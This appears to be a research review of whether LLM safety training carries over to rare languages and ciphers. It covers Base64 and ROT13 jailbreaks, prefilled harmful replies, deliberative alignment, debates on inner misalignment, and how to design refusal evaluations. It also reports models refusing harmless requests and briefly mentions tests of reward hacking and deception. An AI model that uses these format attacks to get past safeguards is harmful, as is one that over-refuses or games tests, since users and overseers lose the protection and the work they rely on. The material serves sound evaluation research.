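Training in six languages with English conversations lowered the rate in all three held-out languages. Dunca and colleagues suspect that the multilingual conversations helped less because they were poorly machine-translated and sometimes made no sense. Training only in English helped in Greek and Vietnamese but seems to have made the model slightly worse in Mandarin, and even in English.

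These differences are small because the original model already refused almost everything. Dunca and colleagues used 100 requests per language and had an automatic grader judge the replies 20 times. Repeated grading reduces the effect of the grader's inconsistency but doesn't increase the number of requests, so the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% in Mandarin amounts to three or four requests.

The comparison between English-only and multilingual training also doesn't separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more training. Dunca and colleagues ran the full procedure separately for each language, so the six-language model apparently received about six times as much adversarial training as the English-only model. Running the procedure six times in English would show whether the extra languages mattered.

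The experiment also provides little evidence about rare languages. Mandarin and Greek are not rare, and although Dunca and colleagues call Vietnamese low-resource, Deng and colleagues put it in their high-resource group. Swahili and Amharic were in the training data. The original model's rate was only 0.5% in Swahili and 0.4% in Amharic, about a tenth of its rate in English. But Dunca and colleagues acknowledge that their grader, developed for English, is inaccurate in both languages, so it may have missed harmful answers.

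BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* describes a smaller experiment that trained the same model on either English safety examples or translated ones. The average share of safe replies across five languages rose from 37.4% to 66.0% with English examples, and to 82.6% when both the requests and the written reasoning were translated. On another set of requests, the share rose from 57.0% to 75.4% and 84.2%. English examples therefore produced about two thirds of the improvement that translated examples did. This is substantial carry-over, but the average could hide a language with none.

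### Teaching a model the policy

Most safety training shows a model which requests to refuse and leaves it to infer the reasons. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way to teach the safety policy itself to the company's o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The developers first trained a model to reason and be helpful, without any safety data. They then put the relevant part of the policy into the prompt and had the model reason about a request before replying. They removed the policy from the resulting examples and trained the model on them, so it had to learn to recall the policy without seeing it. Finally, during reinforcement learning, a separate model that could read the policy scored the replies.

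There is good reason to expect this training to work in unusual formats. A policy concerns what a person is asking for, so a model that decodes a request while reasoning can apply the policy to the decoded text. In OpenAI's example, o1 received a ROT13 request for help hiding payments from the police. It decoded the request into plain English, considered the policy and refused.

But the example doesn't show that learning the policy caused the refusal. Bin Safi found that making small models decode a request before answering often restored refusal with no new training. o1 also wrote in its reasoning that the user had presumably encoded the request to get around the rules, so the encoding itself may have contributed to the refusal. Sending o1 an innocent question in ROT13 would help separate these explanations.

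OpenAI also reported that o1 was better at refusing jailbreak prompts than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and that it refused fewer harmless requests, so o1 hadn't simply become more cautious. But the models came from different training runs, and only o1 reasoned at length before answering. A controlled test would give one copy of a reasoning model ordinary refusal training and another copy policy training, then let both reason for equally long about the same encoded requests.

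The announcement claims "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", meaning situations unlike those in training, but it doesn't name any encoding or language that the developers held out of training. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that people had designed the test jailbreaks against models that don't deliberate, and that new ones would target the reasoning itself.

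### Does the old behaviour remain?

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, examined what happens when models learn this kind of reasoning from other models. They trained six smaller models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on policy-based reasoning and replies written by seven reasoning models. They tested the smaller models on three collections of jailbreaks that didn't overlap with the training data, but they didn't specifically test held-out languages or encodings.

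A larger or safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight replies to the same request, many students that had failed on one attempt gave a safe reply more than half the time, so these students were able to refuse but did not do so consistently.

Pathmanathan and Huang ran each reply through the student and through the same model before safety training, then compared the activations at the last token. The activations were more alike for unsafe replies than for safe ones, which suggests that the unsafe replies came from behaviour the training had left in place. To test this, they chose the reply with the least similar activations from each set of eight. This lowered the rate of successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on the three collections, while choosing at random made almost no difference.

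They describe the loss of general ability as minimal, but the same selection rule reduced scores by 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on a knowledge test. The rule also requires eight replies to every request. The improvement persisted after further reinforcement learning, so that training hadn't removed the old behaviour either.

This evidence comes from small models copying another model's reasoning. For o1, OpenAI generated the reasoning with a model of the same kind as the one it was training and relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, so the old behaviour may be less persistent.

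### Values, documents and character

Developers have also tried to train values directly, in the hope that a model will apply them in situations the training never covered. In a controlled experiment in 2026, Anthropic trained copies of a model on documents that described different values, then gave every copy the same examples of preferences about cheese. When tested on unfamiliar subjects, such as art and transport, each copy expressed preferences that fitted its own documents. Since the cheese examples were identical, the documents must have caused the difference. The documents worked less well without those examples.

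The researchers report a similar effect on more serious behaviour. After a model had trained on such documents, examples from simple conversations could improve its conduct in complex agentic tasks.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. It compares models trained on documents about well-behaved AI systems, models trained on documents about badly behaved ones, and a baseline trained on neither. The kind of document made a clear difference in tests close to the training material. In ordinary chat tests, both kinds improved behaviour by about the same amount, and in agent tests neither had a measurable effect. Without the models trained on documents about bad behaviour, the researchers might have credited the improvement in chat to the good examples.

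Differences in later training may explain the disagreement, because Anthropic's documents worked best alongside examples that the model could interpret using those documents. The two companies also used different models and tests.

In another experiment, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The trained model improved on tests of deception, honesty, sycophancy and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), even though these tests used different tasks and scoring methods from the training. Extra training can't explain the improvement, because the comparison models started from the same point and received equal computing power.

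*Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, found that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour in one set of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test carried over least, improving the score on that test but not on separate audits.

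Training a model on individual formats may not protect it when someone combines them. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) found in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* that an open OpenAI model was much more vulnerable to several jailbreak techniques used together than to the same techniques used separately.

The experiments on values and character held out subjects, tasks and kinds of test, so they don't show how the same models would behave in Yoruba or mathematical bold. Researchers could find out by translating or re-encoding the existing tests, provided they first check that the models can read the new versions.

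## Do the failures show that safety training is shallow?

Researchers often call safety training "shallow" when it fails on an unusual input. They use the word in at least three senses, and training can be shallow in one sense but not the others.

| Meaning of "shallow" | What a tester varies | Sign that training is shallow |
|---|---|---|
| Safety acts only on the first words of a reply | How much of a harmful answer already stands in the reply | The model refuses at the start but continues a harmful answer once it has begun |
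| Safety works only in familiar input formats | The encoding, script or language of the request | The model refuses in English but complies in another format that it can read |
| Safety follows surface cues instead of a principle | Alarming words and actual harm, separately | The model refuses harmless requests that sound alarming and answers harmful ones that don't |

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that some researchers also call safety shallow when it depends on a few attention heads or neurons. Refusal rates in rare formats can't measure that dependence.

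### Safety in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. They tested Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B before and after safety training, using 330 harmful requests. The safety-trained Llama model began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When the researchers made the base Llama model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base Gemma model's rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model can evidently finish a refusal once it is given the opening, so safety training needs to teach it little more than that opening.

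To check whether training had produced this shortcut, they gave the base and safety-trained versions of each model the same harmful answers and compared their predictions at every position, using the same measure of divergence as Qin and colleagues' self-distillation. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model predicted much the same continuation as the base model.

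Training can stop there because making the opening unlikely is enough to make the whole harmful answer unlikely. Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and, having started, completes it with probability 0.8. The chance of the whole answer is 0.4. If training cuts the first probability to 0.01, the chance falls to 0.008. But if anything gets the model past the opening, it still completes the answer with probability 0.8. In the experiment, Llama 2 produced harmful replies 42.1% of the time when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and 57.0% of the time with 40 tokens.

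As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained the model on 256 replies that begin with up to 100 tokens of harmful answer and then turn into refusals. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general ability. The two rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%, and the divergence at later positions rose. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why safety training concentrates on the opening of a reply. If a model already gives the correct next token probability p, a training step raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p, so the model learns little from tokens it can already predict. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token in a refusal rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5.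 At that probability the increase is still half its maximum, whereas the paper's theorem assumes a probability close to 1. The explanation therefore accounts better for weaker learning late in a reply than for a complete lack of learning there. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they have shorter chains of dependence.

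### Recognizing harm deep into a reply

A model may internally represent an answer as harmful even while continuing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested this by inserting the special tokens that mark the start of an assistant's reply into the middle of a reply, then training a linear classifier on the activations there. The classifier separated harmful from harmless replies with over 99.5% accuracy across several model families, and it kept working up to 2,500 tokens into a harmful answer. Classifiers that used the activations at the last ordinary token of the reply did much worse.

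The inserted tokens also changed what the models wrote. These are results for Gemma 2 9B on AdvBench requests, with 500 tokens of a harmful answer already in place:

| Method | Harmful answers refused or stopped |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.4% |
| Model trained with Qi and colleagues' remedy | 58.1% |
| Ordinary model, start-of-reply tokens inserted again | 90.8% |
| Classifier on the activations at those tokens | 100.0% |

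Training on replies that recover from a bad start helps, but its effect fades with depth. Inserting the tokens needs no training and works better here. This result is still consistent with the idea that refusal is tied to the start of a reply, because the tokens make the middle of a reply look like a start. The model recognizes harm deep into the reply, but its tendency to refuse remains tied to the start, where it learned to refuse. On a DeepSeek model with less safety training, the inserted tokens produced fewer refusals even though the classifier still scored near 100%, so researchers could again decode harmfulness that the model didn't act on.

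Reasoning models seem to have a similar problem. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes earlier work in which many poorly aligned reasoning models identified harmful requests and leaned strongly towards refusing through most of their reasoning, but this tendency dropped sharply just before they began to answer.

More recent training methods have changed where in a reply the model's predictions diverge from those of the original model. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports high divergence throughout the reply on safety data and low divergence on general data. This shows that the change in predictions lasts beyond the start of the reply, but a new style of reasoning would also have that effect, so the divergence alone doesn't show that the later text is safer.

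In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) take advantage of this concentration by training a model to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision, then the reply. Most of the divergence occurs around that opening deliberation. Averaged over five multi-turn tests, the share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3 8B. Refusals of harmless questions in XSTest also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% and from 7.2% to 26.4% respectively. A short passage can evidently control a long reply, so a concentrated change isn't necessarily weak.

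None of these measurements used requests in ciphers or rare languages. If a model answers a Base64 request in plain English, the harm is visible in its reply, and inserting the start-of-reply tokens should make it refuse. If it also answers in Base64, it may fail to recognize the harm as well as fail to refuse. Testing both cases would show whether a rare format hides the harm from the model or only disrupts the opening words of its reply. The second possibility is worth testing because, in Wei and colleagues' 2023 experiment, most of the effect of Base64 appeared only when the reply also had to be in Base64, where a refusal can't begin with any of its usual tokens.

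### Shallow in one sense but not in another

Atil and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 was about as safe in rare languages as in English when they sent it plain requests. Its safety was still shallow in another sense, because it weakened once a harmful reply had begun. Zhang and colleagues found that the model refused less than 25% of the time when its reply already started with 100 tokens of a harmful answer.

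In Gemma 2 9B, safety training that extended deeper into the reply didn't protect against changes to the request. The version trained with Qi and colleagues' remedy could often stop in the middle of a harmful answer, but AutoDAN, a program that searches for rewordings of a request, succeeded against it 94% of the time, compared with 92% for the ordinary model.

Llama 3.1 8B's refusals extended to homoglyphs, a rare format, but it refused harmless requests as often as harmful ones. A reaction to a cue, such as the announcement that the text was encoded, explains this better than a principle about harm.

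Cues affect refusal in ordinary text as well. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) distinguishes a request's meaning from its surface wording and argues that models learn to associate the stock refusals in their training data with the wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the explicitly harmful words from training requests and called what was left "refusal triggers". Harmless requests that models wrongly refused were closer to these triggers, in the models' activations, than harmless requests that they answered. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measures how strongly each word in a model's vocabulary pushes it towards refusal. However, in a pre-registered test of small models, Kwon's *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that refusal depended more on actual harm than on alarming words, although the models still refused many harmless requests that sounded alarming.

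A model that relies on cues would fail in rare formats, since most ciphers destroy the cues. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" is a harmless question about stopping a program. In ROT13, "kill" becomes "xvyy", so a model that reacts only to the word would refuse the question in English and answer it in ROT13, while a model that follows a principle should answer both. But failing to refuse a harmful request in ROT13 doesn't show that a model relies on cues, because it may have learned a good principle and be unable to read the request.

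### The argument from jailbreaks to inner misalignment

In *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, Andreoletti draws a much stronger conclusion from these failures, arguing that models haven't absorbed the values their developers tried to teach. Inner misalignment means that a model trained towards one objective has learned to pursue another, and the difference appears when conditions change. Alignment by default is the opposing view that capable models will pick up human values fairly easily because the training data are full of them.

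The argument considers only requests that almost anyone would call seriously harmful, and it has four steps:

- Nobody rewarded the model for answering such requests, so the training signal pointed the right way.
- The model knows that answering is wrong, apparently even while it does so.
- The rule against helping people to cause serious harm is simple and common in the data. Developers train it heavily and have strong commercial reasons to make it work.
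- Refusal still fails when the same request arrives in Zulu, in Base64 or inside a data file.

Andreoletti concludes that models have learned narrow substitutes for the rule, which produce refusals only on familiar inputs. If models don't learn such an easy rule by default, there is little reason to expect them to learn subtler values that way.

Rare formats affect the second step most. A model can know that a kind of request is wrong without recognizing that a particular text is such a request. In Bin Safi's study, most of the small models' replies were off topic, even when the models could identify the request's meaning in a separate test. An off-topic reply is weak evidence that a model knowingly broke a rule. GPT-4o supports Andreoletti's view better, because it could decode nearly all of Handa and colleagues' harmful ROT13 requests and still gave unsafe replies to some of them. But the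 decoding score measures what the model could do when asked to decode, and the model may have answered some requests without first working out their full meaning.

The fourth step has also weakened since 2023. In the same study, GPT-5 gave no unsafe replies in any single cipher, and the gap between common and rare languages has mostly closed for the best models on standard tests. Andreoletti anticipates this progress and argues that success after years of trial and error wouldn't show that alignment was easy, although it would be weak evidence for that. Rivasseau's report that refusal weakens in arbitrary ciphers even in current frontier models is therefore more relevant to the argument than another Base64 result would be.

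### Is it only a failure of robustness?

Machine-learning systems often fail on unfamiliar inputs without having a different objective, as when a speech recognizer struggles with a Glaswegian accent. On this view, refusal is another learned skill that works on some inputs and fails on others, and jailbreaks show that alignment is imperfect, as one reader of the post put it. Andreoletti replies that a lack of robustness doesn't explain the behavior of models that seem to know the rule and break it anyway, but that reply relies on the doubtful second step.

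The robustness account fits rare formats well, provided it doesn't treat them all as attacks, since someone writing in Bengali isn't looking for a weakness. Another reader compared jailbreaks to passwords, because some input will always open the system and security depends on how hard it is to find. Translating a request into Zulu takes almost no effort, so by that standard the early failures were serious whatever the model's goals were.

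The account also has to explain why GPT-4 could still follow instructions in Base64 when its refusals weakened. Training may support some skills much more broadly than others, but that needs testing.

### Can a deceived model have good values?

The next defence is that a model may do something harmful because its beliefs are false, even if its values are good. In the novel *Ender's Game*, a boy destroys an alien planet because adults have told him that he is playing a simulation. His values may be fine, since he is wrong about the facts. Some jailbreaks similarly tell the model a story in which answering would be the right thing to do. A model that believes the story is gullible, but its moral judgement may be sound.

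This doesn't carry over directly to rare formats, because a request in Base64 or Yoruba contains no false claim about the user or the circumstances. A closer comparison is an assistant who forwards a letter in a language they can't read. They haven't been deceived, but forwarding the letter is little evidence of their values.

If the comparison holds, refusal should return once the model has read the request, and refusal did rise in most of Bin Safi's decoding tests. But failure to read the request can't explain a detailed answer on its topic. A model that gives one has processed most of the request's meaning, which leaves open why that processing didn't include the harm.

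### Does alignment belong to the persona?

According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. One of Andreoletti's critics applies a similar view to jailbreaks. The critic argues that a prompt that makes the model play a different character doesn't change the Assistant's values, because the Assistant is no longer answering. On this view, alignment is a property of individual characters rather than of the whole model, just as left-handedness is a property of individual people rather than of the human race.

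Andreoletti answers that safety depends on the whole system. Alignment by default requires that developers can easily give the Assistant good values and easily keep it in charge. Jailbreaks are strong evidence that keeping it in charge isn't easy. They are also weak evidence that giving it good values isn't easy, since some jailbreaks don't involve a change of character.

A cipher doesn't name a character, so here the format itself would have to move the model away from the Assistant persona. That could happen, because enciphered text probably appears more often in pretraining in puzzles than in conversations with a careful assistant, and small models tend to treat an enciphered request as a puzzle. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found a direction in models' activations that tracks how close they are to the Assistant persona, and reports that some prompts and even some ordinary conversations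 can move a model away from it. A tester could measure a model's position along that direction for requests in ROT13 or Yoruba, using harmless requests in the same format to see how much the format alone shifts the activations.

### What each view predicts

| View | Prediction for a rare format | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner misalignment | The model complies even after decoding the request and judging it harmful | Refusal returns whenever the meaning is explicit |
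| Poor robustness | Other skills with equally narrow training weaken too | Only refusal weakens |
| Good values, unread request | Refusal returns after decoding | The model gives detailed harmful answers to requests it has decoded |
| Change of persona | The model moves away from the Assistant when it fails to refuse | It complies while its activations stay close to the Assistant's |

The first two views disagree less than they seem to. Andreoletti's "narrow proxies" and a skill with patchy coverage both describe a model that learned to refuse on familiar inputs and not elsewhere. Calling this inner misalignment adds the claim that the model has its own objective, which should produce a consistent pattern of behavior across formats and tasks. The defenders of personas accept that the whole system can be unsafe. They disagree with Andreoletti mainly about how to fix it, because a developer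 who believes them would work on keeping the model in the Assistant persona before trying to improve that persona's values.

### From missing refusals to goals

A missing refusal says little about goals because so many kinds of model would produce one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a different objective from the intended one. They expect such a model to fail to refuse a Base64 request 60% of the time, and a model with the intended values but poor reading of Base64 to fail 50% of the time. After seeing one failure, the chance of a different objective should rise to

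0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.23

or 23%, barely more than before. Now suppose that the model first decodes the request, writes that it is harmful and then helps anyway. If a well-meaning model would do that only 5% of the time, the same calculation gives 75%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a test that records whether the model understood the request is worth much more than a refusal rate.

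Even the 5% may be too low. Developers also train models to follow instructions, so a model that answers a harmful question may be doing what it was trained to do in a case where it should have refused. That is a serious fault, but the answer serves the user's aim. Evidence that a model has its own goal would have to come from tasks in which it chooses among several actions and keeps choosing those that lead to the same outcome, when neither the user nor the developer has asked for that outcome.

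## How should a systematic evaluation be built?

An evaluation that records only refusals can't show whether the model understood a request, whether it would have refused a harmless request in the same format, or whether a separate filter stopped the request before the model replied. Testers can measure all three with modest extra effort, but only if they plan to do so before collecting replies.

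### Choosing requests and formats

Flawed requests make an evaluation's results unreliable. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* re-examined the 315 requests that Deng and colleagues published in 2023, and GPT-5.2 rated 45 of them benign or mostly harmless, so answering those is probably not a safety failure. Some translations were also badly wrong, including one that changed hot-wiring a car to warming a car. It is safer to write new pairs of harmful and harmless requests and have native speakers check them in every language. If the new requests are unpublished, developers also can't have trained on them.

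If a model refuses less often in Yoruba than in ROT13, the cause could be the script, the vocabulary, the length or several other things. Comparisons are easier to interpret when two formats differ in as little as possible:

| What differs | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| How common the rule is online | ROT13: Jung gvzr vf vg? | Shift of 12: Itmf fuyq ue uf? |
| Script | Devanagari: समय क्या है? | ITRANS: samaya kyA hai? |
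| Length | "What" in decimal codes: 87 104 97 116 | In binary: 01010111 01101000 01100001 01110100 |
| Instructions | The plain request | The wrapper condition |

An evaluation can pair a common format with a rare one that is no harder. For example, people often use ROT13 online but rarely shift letters by 12 places. If a model reads both equally well but refuses harmful requests only in ROT13, it has probably seen refusals in ROT13 during training. Pairs that differ in script are not perfectly matched, because changing the script usually changes the number of tokens too.

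### Estimating distance from the training data

The simplest estimate of a model's familiarity with a language is that language's share of Common Crawl. This share reflects the text developers could have collected, which may differ from what they used, and the measure doesn't cover ciphers.

Token inflation is the number of tokens in the rewritten text divided by the number in the original, and it can be measured for any format. In Zychlinski and Kainan's example, a Caesar cipher had an inflation of 2.3. A high value means the format's character strings were rare in the text used to build the tokenizer.

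Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Because perplexity is an average per token, it can mislead when the same text splits into different numbers of tokens in different formats. Suppose a sentence has 10 tokens and a perplexity of 20 in English, but 23 tokens and a perplexity of 8 in a cipher. The whole sentence carries 10 × log₂ 20 ≈ 43 bits of surprise in English and 23 × log₂ 8 = 69 bits in the cipher, so the model assigns the enciphered sentence a much lower probability despite its lower perplexity. Testers should therefore compare totals for the same sentence. If a closed model's probabilities aren't available, they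 can use those of an open model as a rough substitute.

All three measures concern pretraining, but the test is about safety training, and most developers don't disclose their safety data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for instance, describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material. A tester can say that a format was probably rare in pretraining, but not that it was absent from safety training, unless the data are open or the format is new.

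### Collecting and labelling the replies

The model receives harmful and harmless requests in plain form, in the wrapper condition and in rewritten form. With 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, the first format produces 1,200 replies and each further format produces 800, because all formats can share the plain-text baseline.

The baseline replies should be collected in the same period as the other replies. When *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* repeated a condition, the harm gap moved by 1 to 6 points. Closed models can also change without notice. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) studied nine commercial models, and only one had an identifier that guaranteed a fixed version.

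Testers should check in separate conversations whether the model understands both harmless and harmful requests, using tasks that don't invite a refusal. In the four-option test, Bin Safi counted a request as understood if the model chose the right meaning in at least three of the four orders of the options. A model guessing at random would pass about 5% of the time, and one that always chose B would never pass.

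Testers then give each reply one of four labels: refusal, on-topic answer, off-topic reply or unusable text. Replies that repeat the prompt need a separate mark, and a second judge decides whether each on-topic answer contains usable harmful content. If testers keep these labels for every request, readers can decide for themselves how to count off-topic replies.

### A worked example

Suppose a model refuses 190 of 200 harmful requests in plain text (95%) and 80 when they are rewritten (40%). The refusal rate has fallen by 55 points. The comprehension test gives this breakdown:

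| Rewritten requests | Number | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Not understood | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| All | 200 | 80 | 40% |

If the model had understood every request, and had treated them all like the ones it did understand, it would have refused 70%. The fall then splits into two parts:

- 95 − 70 = 25 points of refusal lost even on understood text
- 70 − 40 = 30 points lost through misunderstanding

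This split estimates how many refusals better comprehension would restore, but it doesn't show which requests the model stopped refusing. If the model refused 95% of each group in plain text, the understood requests account for 25 of the 110 lost refusals (12.5 points) and the misunderstood ones for 85 (42.5 points). The two splits differ because the model would probably have failed to refuse some of the misunderstood requests even if it had understood them.

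The 25 and 30 are approximate. The understood requests may be easier to refuse, perhaps because they are shorter or more blatantly harmful, in which case their 70% refusal rate is a poor estimate for the rest. Comparing how often the model refuses each group in plain text is a partial check. If it refused 99 of the understood requests in plain text and 91 of the others, the loss on understood text is 29 points rather than 25.

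Errors in the comprehension test matter too. Suppose the model passed the test by guessing on 10 of the 100 "understood" requests, and refused only one of those 10. Then it refused 69 of the 90 it really understood, or 77%, and the split becomes 18 and 37.

A more basic problem is that a model may understand a request when asked about it but not use that understanding when it replies, as often happened in Bin Safi's study. In the example, the model understood 30 requests it didn't refuse. If it gave off-topic replies to 20 of them, only the other 10 are cases where it answered a harmful request it could read.

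Pooling several models can also distort the comparison, because a more capable model may both understand more and refuse more. Bin Safi therefore compared refusals of understood requests with refusals of other requests within each combination of model and format. The odds of refusal were 2.44 times as high for understood requests, close to the 2.49 implied by the pooled rates, so differences between models explain little of the link between understanding and refusal.

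### How many requests are enough?

With refusal rates near 50%, a test needs about 385 requests per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two independent groups. With 100 requests per group, it can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. A change in the harm gap involves four refusal rates, so detecting a change of a given size takes about twice as many requests per group.

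The usual margin of error fails near 0% and 100%. If a model refuses none of 46 requests, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, as if the true rate were certain. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed rate p from n requests, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 0 out of 46, this gives 0% to 8%. For the 70 refusals out of 100 in the worked example, it gives 60% to 78%, so the 25-point loss could plausibly be from 17 to 35 points, before considering the other uncertainties.

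Sending the same requests in every condition allows a paired test, which is usually more sensitive than an unpaired one. McNemar's test ignores requests with the same outcome in both conditions and checks whether the rest split evenly. In a comparison from *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Llama 3.1 8B refused seven harmful homoglyph requests that Qwen2.5 7B did not, and Qwen refused none that Llama did not. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur with probability 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 1.6%. When Tülu 3's refusals fell from 99 to 94 during training, only five requests changed outcome, all in the same direction, which gives 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6%.

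Rankings of models need an extra check because the best and worst scores will differ somewhat by chance. In simulations for the same study, four identical models answered the same 100 harmful homoglyph requests, and the best and worst scores typically differed by 4 points.

Repeating requests helps less than adding new ones. If refusal rates vary between requests with variance B, and repeated replies to one request vary with variance W, then n requests with k replies each give an average with standard error

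√((B + W/k) / n)

Suppose the variance between requests (B) is 0.15 and the variance among replies to the same request (W) is 0.10. With 100 requests and one reply to each, the standard error is 5 percentage points. Collecting ten replies to each request lowers it only to 4 points, while collecting one reply to each of 1,000 different requests lowers it to 1.6 points with the same total number of replies. Jordan likewise found that precision depended mainly on the number of requests.

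Repeating requests still helps to find those a model handles inconsistently. When Jordan repeated harmless or controversial prompts that a model had refused once, Claude Opus 5 gave mixed results on 30 of 354 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 105 of 774.

### Checking the judge and the reply length

Searching replies for phrases such as "I cannot" is a poor way to count refusals. In Jordan's data, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while two AI judges put it at 20.9%. The method's figure was higher because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, which words its refusals more conversationally, the method gave 7.0% and the judges gave 11.5%.

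AI judges need checking in every format, because a judge that is reliable in English may misread Arabizi. Raw agreement between judges can mislead here. Cohen's kappa corrects it for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In Bin Safi's study, the two AI judges agreed on 95.0% of the replies in Arabic and 76.7% in Arabizi. The corresponding kappas, which correct for chance agreement, are much closer together, at 0.64 and 0.53. Almost all the Arabic replies engaged with the request, so the judges would have agreed on about 86% of them by chance, compared with about 50% in Arabizi.

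The people who check the judge also need to read the language. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, human evaluators agreed with the judge on 93.2% to 96.6% of 300 replies. Native speakers read the Chinese, Thai and Bengali replies, but the evaluators used Google Translate for the other languages, so translation errors could have misled them.

The limit on reply length also affects results. Bin Safi cites earlier work in which changing this limit alone shifted the rate of successful attacks by up to 30 points. A token limit also allows less text in rare formats. At the rates in Zychlinski and Kainan's example, 256 tokens would hold about 1,230 characters of English but only 540 of a Caesar cipher. When replies are also in the rare format, testers should base the limit on the length of the decoded text.

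### Is the language difficult, or the request?

A model may fail on a Swahili request because it is less safe in Swahili generally or because that particular request is harder to recognize as harmful in Swahili. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can help separate the two. It was designed to distinguish students' ability from the difficulty of exam questions. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, each model plays the part of a student, each request is a question, and a safe reply counts as a correct answer:

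P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The other symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general |
| δ | How much safer or less safe the model is in this language |
| β | How difficult the request is in English |
| γ | How difficult the language is across all requests |
| τ | Extra difficulty of this request in this language |
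| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

Suppose α = 1, θ = 2, δ = 0 and β = 0.5. In English, where γ and τ are zero, the chance of a safe reply is σ(1.5), or 82%. If Swahili has γ = 0.7, the chance falls to 69% for a typical request of the same difficulty, with τ = 0. For a request with τ = 1, it falls to 45%, which an average over all Swahili requests would not show.

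The data alone can't determine these values, because adding 0.3 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 0.3 from every Swahili τ would leave all the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore assumed that most values of τ were small, and that τ was close to zero for 40 requests whose difficulty seemed stable across languages. They also measured everything relative to English. When they used other reference languages, two lists of the 100 requests with the highest τ shared only about 55 requests on average. A high τ is therefore a good reason to inspect a request, but the exact ranking is unreliable.

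The study fitted the formula to 1.9 million replies in ten languages from 61 configurations of closed models, many of which differed only in sampling settings. Javanese and Swahili had the most requests that were harder than in English even after allowing for the language's overall difficulty. But 22 configurations were least safe in English itself, including all 16 of xAI's Grok configurations and all four of DeepSeek's. Grok gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Correcting for requests it hadn't understood changed its rates by less than a percentage point.

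On another set of requests, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English, but eight Grok configurations were no longer among them and eight GPT configurations were new. Which models show this pattern therefore depends partly on the requests.

The method predicted results fairly well for a language left out of the fitting, with an AUC of 0.875. For a model family left out, it did slightly worse (0.834) than using the average for each request and language (0.863).

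Item response theory doesn't by itself separate safety from comprehension, because a confused reply usually counts as safe. A tester could fit the formula separately to comprehension scores and to refusals of requests the model understood. The formula isn't specific to languages, so γ could also represent the difficulty of ROT13.

### Did the model refuse, or did a filter?

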